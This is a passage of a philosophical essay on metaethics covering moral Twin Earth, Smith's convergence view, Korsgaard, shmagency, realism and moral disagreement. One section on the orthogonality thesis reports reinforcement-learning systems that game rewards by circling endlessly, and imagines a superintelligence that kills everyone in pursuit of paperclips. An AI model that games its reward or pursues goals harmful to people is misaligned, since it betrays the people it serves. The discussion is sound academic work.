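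Suppose a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. A visitor from Utilitas says this would not be wrong, and her host on Kantopia says it would. Horgan and Timmons expect us to think that the two disagree and at least one is mistaken. If so, the word "wrong" does not work the way "water" does.

They were arguing against Richard Boyd's theory that a moral word refers, roughly, to whatever property regulates its use over time. On his view, if different properties regulate "wrong" on the two planets, the word has a different meaning on each. Sean Holland's *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth* (2001) later applied the case to accounts like Lewis's. Rigidification has the same problem as Boyd's theory. If "wrong" means "what we, as we actually are, would disapprove of", the visitor is talking about the responses of people on Utilitas, and her host is talking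 about those of people on Kantopia. Both can be right, just as both speakers can be about water. Removing "actually" would not make them disagree, since each would still be talking about her own people.

This objection arises from the same feature that made rigidification attractive. Tying the word to one population's actual responses keeps its meaning the same when we imagine that population changing. But it also means that if another population's word is tied to that population's own responses, the word has a different meaning.

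### Replies from theories of reference

One reply is to question the intuition. Janice Dowell argues that speakers' competence makes them good judges of their own language but gives them no special authority about what people in an imaginary community would mean. Dogramaci is also unsure about such cases. He wonders whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs really disagreed about whether it was "permissible" to remove the heart from a human sacrifice. He mentions the experiments of Sarkissian and colleagues, but doubts that other people's opinions can settle the matter.

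Dogramaci has a reason to welcome the conclusion that such communities do not really disagree. Suppose a hundred communities all disagree about morality, and we have no special evidence that ours is right. Then the chance that our views are correct is at best one in a hundred. He calls this a moral lottery, adapting a metaphor from Sharon Street, who argues that evolution could easily have given us quite different values. But if the communities use different moral concepts, their views do not conflict and can all be correct.

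His argument relies on a principle about how beliefs get their content, which he calls Truth-Max. Within certain limits, the correct interpretation of someone's beliefs is the one on which as many of them as possible are true. Harman and Street use similar reasoning to support relativism. They make moral claims true by adding a reference to someone's moral attitudes, *m*. Dogramaci thinks that *m* should help to determine which concept a community has, without becoming part of what its members assert:

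*Relativist: R(Caligula, stopping the torture, m)*

*Dogramaci: Rₘ(Caligula, stopping the torture)*

On the first analysis, whether Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people can depend on his own attitudes. On the second, it does not, because *m* only identifies which relation our word "reason" refers to. Dogramaci compares this with the sentence "Snow is white", whose truth depends on what its words mean in English, although it is about snow, not English. The second analysis holds our actual concept of a reason fixed, as rigidification holds our actual responses fixed, so we can say that Caligula has a reason to stop whatever he cares about.

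Dogramaci assigns concepts to whole communities, so a racist congressman can't make his views true by using a private concept of what is right. But on Dogramaci's proposal, a community's moral word applies to the things its members typically apply it to. If nearly everyone in a slave society calls slavery permissible, it probably is permissible in their sense of the word. An abolitionist in that society who used the same concept would be mistaken to deny this, unless her society had misapplied the concept. Dogramaci can say that slavery was wrong in our sense of the word, but the abolitionist was not using the word that way.

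Dogramaci also discusses the objection that his proposal replaces a lottery of beliefs with a lottery of concepts. We might have ended up with a concept on which it was right to scream at anything purple. Matti Eklund asks how we can know that we have the right moral concepts. Dogramaci replies that the word "right" in this question is one of our own, so our own concepts settle the answer. This reply is hard to refute, but people on Utilitas and Kantopia could defend their own concepts in the same way.

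Williams tries to preserve the intuition that the people of the two planets disagree. He adopts a principle that Dogramaci calls Rationality-Max, on which the correct interpretation of a person makes her as rational as possible, even if many of her beliefs are then false. Suppose that a word expresses the concept of wrongness if people move directly from applying it to blaming someone. Suppose also, for illustration, that Kant's moral theory is true. Sally has thought carefully about ethics and concluded that acts are wrong when they fail to maximise happiness. She blames people for acts she calls "wrong", so she has the same concept as a Kantian and has reached a false but reasonable conclusion about which acts are wrong. If the people of Utilitas are like Sally, they disagree with the people of Kantopia.

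Williams contrasts Sally with Suzy, who calls an act "wrong" as soon as she sees that it fails to maximise happiness, without relying on any theory. There is no definite answer to whether Suzy has our concept of wrongness. Dogramaci argues that most people are more like Suzy, since someone who looks at a pork chop and thinks it is fine to eat does not consult a moral theory first. He also questions whether Sally's belief is rational, which depends on what counts as evidence in ethics. The pork chop is a weak example, though, because someone who eats pork without thinking may still change her mind after visiting a pig farm, whereas for Suzy the link between happiness and wrongness is part of what "wrong" means.

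### What a wider community adds

Rigidification keeps a standard the same when people change, but any group or agent can use it. A gang could define "good" as what its members, as they actually are, would approve of. The planner that wants only to count sand could do the same with its own approval. If someone gave the planner a new aim tomorrow, counting sand would still be good by the original standard. Rigidification therefore doesn't distinguish the human standard from these others.

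A theorist who appeals to a community of informed, socially sophisticated beings doesn't need the word "actually", because she defines the judges by their abilities and dispositions rather than as the human beings who happen to exist. If the pill makes people stop caring about their victims' complaints, they no longer qualify as judges and their approval of cruelty doesn't count. But a subtler pill might make them approve of cruelty while leaving them able to reflect and concerned about complaints. They would then remain judges, and their approval would prevent cruelty from being wrong. The theorist has to argue that this concern and the approval of cruelty would not both survive full reflection.

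This view also allows the visitor from Utilitas and her host on Kantopia to disagree. Both come from societies whose members blame one another, feel guilt and listen to complaints, so both peoples probably belong to the community. One speaker affirms what the other denies, provided that "wrong" on each planet means what the whole community would disapprove of, even though each population mostly hears from its own members. The theorist can borrow from Williams and say that "wrong" has this meaning wherever social beings use it to hold each other responsible. If the two peoples still respond differently after reflecting together, the judges will be divided about the sheriff, and framing the innocent man will be neither good nor wrong.

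The Twin Earth objection arises again for beings outside the community. Solitary planners on another planet might use "wrong" for anything that slows down the counting of sand. If one of them says that torturing a stranger isn't wrong, its word seems to mean something else, because the planners don't use it to express guilt or resentment, or to answer complaints. Here the community theorist can accept what Yudkowsky says about translation.

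A species that only just fails the membership rule is a harder case for the theory. Suppose its members live in groups, resent betrayal and feel guilt, but give no weight to complaints from those of low rank. They call it "right" to work such individuals to death. We would surely think we disagreed with them, as we do with human slaveholders. The theorist can say that they use "right" for the community's standard and misapply it. But she then needs to explain why their word refers to the standard of a community they don't belong to, rather than that of beings like themselves.

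## The claim that every rational agent would endorse the good

The slaveholding species is a problem for the community theorist because she has to separate judges from outsiders. She would not have to do this if reason alone led every agent to the same moral outlook. The slaveholders, Hume's knave and the planner that counts sand would then all endorse the good once they were fully rational, and each would have a categorical reason to pursue it, whatever they had wanted before. Philosophers call this position moral rationalism.

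Neither Firth nor the community theorist has to accept that every rational agent would endorse the good, since both need agreement only among the judges they have chosen. The claim goes further than their theories because it rules out an agent who understands morality perfectly but has no reason to be moral. Two of its best-known modern defences come from Michael Smith, who contributed to the 1989 symposium with Lewis, and Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who develops Kant's ethics.

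### Smith's fully rational selves

Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about three claims that seem plausible one at a time but are hard to combine. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them roughly as follows:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges that an act is right has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it.
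3. Motivation takes a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are separate things.

If moral judgements are beliefs, the third claim implies that they can't by themselves motivate anyone, but the second suggests that they do. The emotive theory rejects the first claim, that moral judgements are beliefs. Railton rejects the second by allowing that a rational knave may see that he is being unjust and not care.

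Smith keeps all three by proposing that beliefs about reasons are beliefs about what we would want if we were fully rational:

*S has a reason to do x in circumstances C if and only if S, if she were fully rational, would want herself to do x in C.*

Suppose Karl believes that a fully rational Karl would want him to visit his sick aunt, but he doesn't want to go. Smith thinks this combination is incoherent, so a rational person who forms the belief will tend to acquire the desire. The belief therefore leads to motivation without itself being a desire. The fully rational Karl advises the actual Karl, as Lonnie-Plus advised Lonnie, and is not a model for him to copy.

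Smith takes most of his account of full rationality from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. According to the summary in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999), a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has every relevant true belief and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly. Smith adds that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic, and that her desires should form a coherent whole. None of these conditions refers to morality. If Smith had required the agent to want what is right, his account would have been circular, like a theory that defines the funny by what amuses certain judges and then defines those judges by their sense of the funny.

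Williams thought that fully rational people could still want different things, and so have different reasons. Smith rejects this because it would make "reason" mean "reason for Ines" when Ines says it and "reason for Karl" when Karl says it. He also thinks it would make our reasons depend on whatever desires we happened to start with, which he calls "an entirely arbitrary matter". He therefore requires the desires of fully rational agents to converge. On his view, there is a reason to do x in circumstances C only if all fully rational agents would want themselves to do x if they were in C.

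"All" includes merely possible agents. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why the agreement of everyone who actually exists would not be enough. Suppose everyone alive wanted only to maximize pleasure in the world. That would be an accident. In another possible world everyone might want something else, so the moral facts there would be different. On Smith's view, the alien and the planner count as much as any human being, provided we imagine them as fully rational.

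Agents who agree in this way can still like different drinks. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he treats this preference as part of his circumstances. He can agree that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. Sobel points out that this works only for tastes. He borrows an example from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he would like the taste. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even in situations where he would enjoy it. Fully rational agents would therefore have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes, and also share all their ideals, including some that have little to do with morality. For example, one person wants to dress fashionably even if she stops caring about fashion, while another thinks dressing fashionably matters only as long as she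 cares about it.

### What follows if they do not converge

*The Moral Problem* holds that if fully rational agents would not converge, nobody has any normative reasons, which are reasons that justify what we do. Moral claims imply that such reasons exist, so they would then be false in the way Mackie thought. Dalsotto (2018) argues that Smith's account does lead to the conclusion that nobody has normative reasons.

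Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, because it would mean that persistent disagreement among ideal agents could leave him with no reason to avoid pain, or to choose a flavour of ice cream he likes over one that disgusts him. He also rejects a milder version, on which each reason requires agreement only about the desire that supports it. He thinks that liking chocolate is reason enough to choose it, whatever other rational agents want.

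Sobel also questions Smith's grounds for requiring convergence. If Ines and Karl argue about whether Karl has a reason to visit his aunt, they are both talking about what Karl would want after proper deliberation, and one of them can be wrong. So they can disagree about a reason even if reasons differ from person to person. This reply works for a particular person's reasons, but it does not establish the reasons Smith was looking for, which apply to every rational agent. Sobel accepts that his side may have to do without those.

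Smith argues that moral arguments tend to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people are discovering moral truths. He expects more agreement as religious belief declines and people learn to think more critically. Sobel replies that many past agreements rested on false beliefs or religious authority, or arose among people who already shared a moral vocabulary. In other cases, the people being persuaded were in no position to object. Smith needs cases in which very different cultures came to agree because the arguments were good. Even these would show only that humans agree, while Smith's claim covers all possible agents. Sobel also notes that if actual agreement were enough, we could make our moral views correct by killing everyone who disagreed.

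Thirty years after the book, Smith conceded that his defence of convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's arguments, finds reasons to reject the premises, and ends up with coherent beliefs and desires, but only Shinger is a utilitarian. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of the two must have reasoned badly. Smith can't say that it was whoever missed the moral truth, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to show that there is a moral truth. In 1994 he had blamed such failures on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what counts as arrogance without assuming which conclusion was right.

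Smith still thinks that morality, if it exists, gives every agent categorical reasons. But he has abandoned the argument that such reasons exist because careful reasoners would end up agreeing.

### Korsgaard's argument from one's own humanity

Korsgaard does not predict where a discussion would end. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who acts for a reason is already committed to valuing other people. The argument has roughly these steps:

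1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so she needs reasons.
2. She gets her reasons from practical identities, which are descriptions under which she values herself, such as "nurse", "friend" or "citizen".
3. She could give up almost any of these identities, but she needs some identity to have reasons to act. She has this need because she is a reflective being, not because she is a nurse or a friend.
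4. If she treats anything as a reason, she must therefore value herself as a reflective being. In Kant's terms, she must value her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so if her own humanity gives her reasons, so does everyone else's.
6. She must therefore value the humanity of everyone.

"Humanity" here means the capacity to choose one's aims by reflecting on them. An alien could have this capacity, and so could the planner, if it can ask whether counting sand is worth doing. Korsgaard's conclusion would give both of them moral protection and moral obligations.

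The fifth step is the most disputed. An egoist can say that her humanity gives her reasons and yours gives you reasons, but that neither of you has to act on the other's. Korsgaard's reply draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible. She thinks that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. If you are tormenting a stranger and he shouts at you to stop, you can't hear his words as mere noise. You understand that he is giving you a reason, and when he asks how you would like it if someone did this to you, you have to think about the answer.

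But understanding someone's reason is different from sharing it. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to capture her queen, and this gives her no reason to let him. Korsgaard could answer that the players share a deeper reason, since both of them want a good game. However, the argument also has to work for a torturer and his victim, who have no such common project.

The planner also casts doubt on the fourth step. It may regard its ability to reflect as only a tool for counting, and be willing to replace itself with a faster counter that never reflects. Korsgaard would say that the planner must value itself if it thinks its choice is what makes the counting worthwhile. The planner could reply that it never thought this about its choice, and that it only wants the sand counted.

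### Coherent Caligula

Gibbard illustrated the difficulty in his 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. He imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. Unlike the historical Caligula, who may have been confused or badly informed, this one knows exactly what his victims feel, imagines it as vividly as Firth's observer would, and takes pleasure in their suffering.

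Smith requires all fully rational agents to converge, so a single possible agent who passes every test of full rationality and still wants to torture people would refute him. Caligula seems to pass Smith's tests rather well, since his information is complete and his desires, which all serve a single aim, are more unified than ours. The example refutes Korsgaard only if it shows that Caligula can value his own project without committing himself to valuing his victims.

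Kantians can object that describing Caligula as coherent does not show that a coherent Caligula is possible. We can also describe a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, but there is no largest prime. On Korsgaard's view, Caligula contradicts himself when he treats his own humanity as a source of reasons and his victims' humanity as worthless. Real tyrants are not counterexamples to her view. Mulgan points out in *The ethics of ET* that Kantians claim only that agents' motives converge to the extent that they behave rationally, and that Kantians admit actual agents always fall short of full rationality.

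This is a fair reply, but it relies on the disputed fifth step. We can prove the contradiction in the prime number case to anyone who understands arithmetic, but Caligula understands Korsgaard's argument and still asks why a reason for his victim must be a reason for him. Until someone can answer him, the example gives us good grounds to doubt that reason alone condemns him, although it doesn't prove that reason can't.

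### Street's eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that Caligula is possible, and in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) she defends a group of "ideally coherent eccentrics", including a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass and Parfit's man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays. She thinks these characters seem irrational mainly because we imagine them as ordinary people with one bizarre preference. If we describe them in enough detail to make sense of their lives, they seem more like members of another species. On her view, what matters to any agent depends on the values it starts from, so a coherent Caligula has every reason to torture people, however much reason the rest of us have to stop him.

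For this strategy to succeed, the extra detail must make the strange preference intelligible without replacing it with an ordinary one. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, argues that Street's version of the Tuesday case fails this test. Street imagines a man, Indy, whose psychology changes each Tuesday so that he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. On other days he looks ahead to Tuesday's pain with the same calm. He doesn't seem irrational. But Chappell points out that Indy, locked in a dungeon with no calendar, could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. His preference therefore seems to depend on how bad the pain will be for him, not on what day it is.

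Chappell proposes a test in which Indy chooses between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would produce whichever he chose, and would make him feel the Tuesday suffering in full, if necessary by making him believe it was Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane but does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and Chappell thinks he then looks as irrational as Parfit said.

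The test shows that Indy seems sensible in large part because he hardly suffers on Tuesdays, but not that the man who chooses Tuesday is incoherent. Street could accept that man as another eccentric. Caligula is a better example for her purposes than Indy, because nothing in Caligula's story makes the suffering less real. We can find him horrifying without finding a mistake in his reasoning.

The community theorist can let Street describe Caligula as perfectly rational, since being rational would not be enough to make him a judge.

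### The shmagency objection

A Kantian might look for a moral standard that applies to Caligula just because he is an agent. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, uses the name "constitutivism" for views that try to ground norms in what makes something an action or an agent, and he credits Korsgaard and David Velleman with much of their influence. The usual comparison is between agency and chess. Anyone who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess, so the rules apply to every player without further argument. Constitutivists hope that agency has rules like this too.

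Smith now takes a similar approach. He observes that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite feeds successfully off its host, and we can say so without approving of parasites. An agent is a being that forms beliefs and acts to satisfy its desires, so an ideal agent has these capacities to the fullest extent and exercises them reliably. Smith argues that such an agent would want to protect and not hinder the exercise of these capacities, both in itself at other times and in other agents. That would give even Caligula a reason to leave people alone. Part of the argument is plausible for the planner, which needs its later self to keep thinking clearly to finish counting. But the planner's interest in its own future abilities doesn't obviously extend to anyone else's, so Smith, like Korsgaard, has to explain how to get from concern for oneself to concern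 for others.

Enoch's objection in *Agency, shmagency* (2006) applies even if that gap can be closed. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aims or standards that constitutivists say all agents must have. If we tell it that agents necessarily care about humanity, it can reply that it isn't an agent, then, and ask why it should become one. Similarly, someone who learns that what she is doing doesn't count as chess may simply carry on with her own game.

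The objection succeeds only if we need a reason to be agents for the standards of agency to have authority over us. A common reply is that nobody can opt out of agency. Asking for a reason is a form of deliberation, which is something agents do, so the shmagent can't raise its question without becoming an agent. But being unable to stop doing something does not by itself give us a reason to do it well. If kidnappers forced a man to play chess for the rest of his life, he would still need a reason to care about winning.

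Other defenders of constitutivism deny that we need a reason to be agents. In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons to act, even if no one had a reason to be an agent. A parent has reasons to look after her child, for instance, whether or not she had a reason to become a parent. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), also thinks philosophers have overestimated the objection. He denies that the norm's authority depends on whether agency can validate itself.

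These replies weaken Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent, but they don't help with a being that falls outside the definition of an agent. If being an agent requires caring about humanity, a planner that doesn't care is not an agent in this sense, and agents' reasons don't apply to it. If agency requires only beliefs, desires and effective action, the planner is certainly an agent, but it is much harder to derive concern for others from agency so defined.

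### Robust realism

Enoch doesn't conclude from this that morality lacks authority. He is a robust realist, and thinks that torture is wrong independently of anyone's actual or idealised responses. Like the community theorist, he can therefore say that torture would be wrong even if a fully informed Caligula endorsed it. They say so for different reasons:

| View | What makes torture wrong | Is it a problem if a coherent Caligula endorses torture? |
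|---|---|---|
| Smith in 1994 | All fully rational agents would want themselves not to torture | Yes |
| Korsgaard | It denies the value of humanity, which every agent must accept | Yes |
| The community view | All the informed, social judges would disapprove of it | Only if he qualifies as a judge |
| Robust realism | It is wrong independently of anyone's responses | No |

A robust realist can also say that Caligula has a categorical reason to stop, without claiming that he would recognise it or care about it. Parfit similarly said that a man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays still has a reason to avoid it on those days. Smith agrees that a moral realist can do without convergence, but thinks that anyone who accepts realism because they are a rationalist should keep it.

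Some realists also make the stronger claim. Mulgan describes a view on which every being with enough moral understanding would recognise a single set of moral facts and want to act on them, and he suggests that discovering life elsewhere would support it. If life were common, we would expect at least one civilisation to have spread visibly across the galaxy, but we see none. Perhaps every species advanced enough to do so discovers objective values and decides not to. Mulgan calls his conclusions very speculative, and this explanation requires advanced aliens to converge on an unusual value, something like leaving the universe alone, because a civilisation that wanted as many happy beings as possible would fill the galaxy with them. A simpler explanation could be that civilisations tend to destroy themselves or run out of resources.

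Robust realism has its own difficulty with minds unlike ours. If moral facts are independent of all our responses, it seems lucky that evolution gave us values that match them. This worry motivates Street's comparison with a lottery.

In reply, Chappell first asks how we would judge whether an alien species was morally reliable. If we knew nothing about its members, we would have no reason to trust their moral views. But we could look at what they value. If they were sympathetic and wanted other sentient beings to do well, we could be fairly confident that they were on the right track, whatever process had shaped them, whereas if they enjoyed gratuitous torture, we would conclude that they were not.

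This method uses our own moral judgements, so it can't provide independent proof that those judgements are reliable. Chappell thinks the demand for such proof is unreasonable. He quotes Parfit's comparison with a despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without making any assumptions about the time. They would fail, but the clock might still be right. Chappell also rejects the lottery's odds. Each lottery ticket has the same chance because a random draw decides the winner, but no random draw decided whether pain is bad. He thinks pain is far more likely to be bad than good, and sees nothing in Street's argument that should change his mind.

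An alien that considered torture the greatest good could say the same about its own view. Chappell accepts that the two positions have the same form but says that the alien's is wrong in substance. A realist can consistently hold this, since an equally confident person's mistake does not make anyone else mistaken. But this reply will not persuade the alien, and it leaves luck as the only explanation of how our minds came to match the moral facts.

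### Would greater intelligence bring moral motivation?

Bostrom's planner belongs to a debate about artificial intelligence, in which the question is whether a machine far more intelligent than we are would be moral as a result. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies this. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something that an agent wants for its own sake. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), defends the thesis with an argument that we can set out as follows:

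1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are.
2. Something can motivate a superintelligence only if it serves the goals that the system already has.
3. In most situations, changing a final goal makes it less likely that the original goal will be achieved.
4. A superintelligence with a bad final goal would therefore usually have no motive to change it, however well it understood morality.

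A footballer who wants her team to win has a similar reason not to take a pill that would make her support the opposing team. Dung concludes that a superintelligence would not necessarily have good goals, but doesn't claim that anyone will build one or that its goals would probably be bad.

One objection is that intelligence and moral insight seem to develop together. In his own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg may be an exception. Railton has suggested, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to a situation's moral features may be closely linked to learning to respond to its other features. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon add that if humans can reconsider their goals, a superintelligence should be able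 to too.

Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and be able to reconsider its goals, but argues that it might not want to. Humans seem to revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations. Perhaps our real final goals are biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. Or perhaps human goals depend on reasoning in a way that a machine's goals do not. The first explanation makes it hard to understand hunger strikers, who put a cause ahead of food, so the second seems more promising.

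Another objection, from Olle Häggström, combines three claims from metaethics: there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and so, it seems, would want to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to accept that link, so we can't work out from the two figures how many accept both.

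Dung replies that the link between judgement and motivation is a condition on what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that moral knowledge will cause good behaviour. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a philosopher who accepts the link will say, as Hare did, that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, but the machine will still have killed everyone. Häggström could respond that a machine that can't make moral judgements must lack moral knowledge, and so isn't superintelligent in every respect. Dung answers that the machine lacks the right motivation, which no amount of extra intelligence would supply.

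He also finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward its designers specify. Designers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become very good at obtaining it. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned more points than playing properly. Dung leaves open whether such simple rewards could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, and whether the argument extends to systems trained in other ways.

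None of this refutes Smith or Korsgaard, because they take rationality to require more than skill at achieving goals. Kantians also reject the second premise, since they think reason can motivate an agent without serving any goal it already has. They could agree with Dung that a very intelligent machine might never give up its goal of making paperclips, and conclude that the machine was not fully rational.

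## Would the idealised judges agree?

The community theorist does not need Smith's claim that every rational agent would agree, but she and Firth both need agreement among their chosen judges. If ideal observers disagreed about most acts, Firth's theory would still set one standard for every speaker, but that standard would rarely determine whether an act was right or wrong.

Robust realists depend less on idealised judges agreeing than ideal-observer theorists do. If two excellent judges disagree, a realist can say that one of them is mistaken, but an ideal-observer theorist can't. Enoch argues in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that disagreement does not undermine robust realism.

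The disagreements that threaten ideal-observer theorists are those that would persist in ideal circumstances, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls "radical". Many ordinary disagreements pose no such threat. People who argue about the death penalty often have different beliefs about its effects, and better evidence might bring them together. Others are protecting their own interests, or have never thought the matter through.

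### Brandt, Firth and the Hopi

Brandt raised this problem in 1955, in a short article that also praised Firth's theory. He doubted that full information and impartiality would make everyone respond alike, because people's attitudes depend partly on their upbringing, and learning more about an act need not undo the influence of upbringing. Firth replied in the same journal and kept his absolutist analysis.

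Brandt had already proposed a relativist alternative in *Hopi Ethics* (1954), where "it would be wrong to do X" means roughly "I would feel obliged not to do X if I were normal, impartial and fully informed". The word "I" makes it relativist by Firth's test.

The book also contained Brandt's best evidence. He had studied the moral views of the Hopi, a Native American people of Arizona. One of the differences he found between them and white Americans was in their views on the treatment of animals. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected.

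Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain this. If the Hopi had thought that birds feel no pain, or that suffering animals receive a reward after death, they would have disagreed with white Americans about the facts and might have shared their values. He found no such belief. If anything, the Hopi regarded animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes to animal suffering.

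Michele Moody-Adams and others have criticised this conclusion. It is hard to show that two groups understand an act in exactly the same way, since people may not mention a belief that seems obvious to them. Tolerating a children's game is also different from approving of it after reflection.

Firth could add that the Hopi were not omnipercipient, so they may have known that the birds suffered without vividly imagining it. Brandt's white readers were not omnipercipient either, since most of them ate meat without picturing the slaughterhouse. The Hopi case is fairly good evidence that people can agree about the facts and still differ morally, but it doesn't show whether they would still differ if their imagination were unlimited.

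John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich later looked for a clearer example in research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Cohen and Nisbett argued that white Southerners in the United States had inherited a "culture of honour" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding families in places such as Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge discouraged cattle thieves. In one experiment, the psychologists sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed a man for boasting about an affair with his fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North.

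Doris and his colleagues tentatively suggest that this disagreement would persist under ideal conditions, because neither side seems ignorant of any relevant fact. One reply, drawn from David Brink's work, is that failing to reflect systematically on one's moral beliefs is itself a shortcoming. A Southerner who learned that his code had begun as a way to protect cattle might reconsider it. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, examines whether such studies can rule out the usual ways of explaining a disagreement away. The evidence does not rule them out, since nobody has tested what happens to the two groups' views after long and careful reflection.

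Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) put stories about harmful acts to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, and found that the groups differed in how much it mattered to them whether someone had caused the harm on purpose. A critic argues in the blog post *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* that the study has serious weaknesses in its theory and methods. If the finding is sound, people differ in how they judge as well as in what they condemn, and two informed judges might agree on every detail of an accident and still disagree about blame.

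### Carson's conclusion and Parfit's prediction

The American philosopher Thomas Carson, who defended a version of the ideal-observer theory in *The Status of Morality* (1984), accepted that ideal observers could disagree. He concluded that the theory should be relativised, so that a moral judgement may be correct for one person and incorrect for another. Kawall reports that by 2000 Carson held that God's preferences settle moral questions in any world where a suitable God exists, and kept a form of ideal-observer theory for worlds without one. This view avoids the problem of disagreement where such a God exists, because there is only one judge, but ideal observers in other worlds may still disagree.

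Parfit expected agreement. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that secular moral reasoning was still young, because religion had constrained moral inquiry for most of history, as it had hampered science before the scientific revolution. He concluded that it was too early to infer from philosophers' disagreements that they would never agree. In *On What Matters* (2011) he went further and predicted that people would have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, had carefully considered the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He tried to support this by arguing that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics recommend the same principles.

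Parfit was a realist, so he took agreement in ideal conditions to be a sign that people can recognise moral truths. For Firth, the agreement of ideal observers would itself make moral claims true. But both have reason to worry if the prediction of agreement is wrong. Parfit admitted that deep disagreement in ideal conditions would make it hard to believe that we can recognise moral truths at all.

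Whether philosophers agree should be good evidence of whether idealised judges would, since philosophers are trained to reason about morality and know each other's arguments. Brian Leiter gives their disagreements special weight for this reason, and utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes acts right. Parfit answers that they need more time. This may be true, but he set no date by which they should agree, so continued disagreement can never show that he was wrong.

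To decide whether a disagreement is radical, we need to know what counts as a distortion. Philosophers dispute this too, which affects all the evidence so far. Many count emotional influence as a distortion, while others think emotions can help people notice what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement concludes that confident estimates may be premature until someone produces a clear and complete list of distortions. The abstract of a recorded talk, Canal-U's *The persistence of moral disagreement*, says recent studies suggest that disagreement would persist, but that much depends on how one describes the ideal conditions.

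### Three judges and three policies

Neither Brandt nor Parfit explained in detail how moral facts could depend on judges who rank the options differently. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) found that metaethicists had not discussed this at length. He approaches it through social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's rankings into one. He calls the judges "ideal advisors" and supposes that they are rational, well informed and impartial. He asks which of two options is morally better, rather than whether an act is right or wrong.

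Adler sees no reason why impartial judges must agree. He imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and prefers much higher taxes because they would make people's lives more equal, even at a substantial cost to overall well-being. She says equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. Another judge with a different upbringing could be equally impartial and give more weight to total well-being.

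Suppose a government can afford only one of three policies. The first would make people happier but restrict their choices, the second would give them more freedom but make them somewhat less happy, and the third would improve their health. Three judges, a human, an alien and a member of some other social species, all know everything relevant and regard happiness, liberty and health as good, but they rank the policies differently.

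| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Happiness | Liberty | Health |
| Alien | Liberty | Health | Happiness |
| Third judge | Health | Happiness | Liberty |

If the majority decides, the happiness policy is better than the liberty policy, because the human and the third judge prefer it. The liberty policy is better than the health policy, because the human and the alien prefer it. But the health policy is better than the happiness policy, because the alien and the third judge prefer it. This ranking is circular, so whichever policy the government picks, a majority of the judges would prefer another.

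None of the judges has made a mistake. Each has a consistent ranking, and more information won't help because they already have all of it. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. In an election, a chairman can end one with a casting vote or a rule about the order of voting. A theory of moral truth can't use such remedies, because "morally better than" can't be cyclic and the order in which someone compares the policies shouldn't affect which is better.

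### Adler's Unanimity Rule

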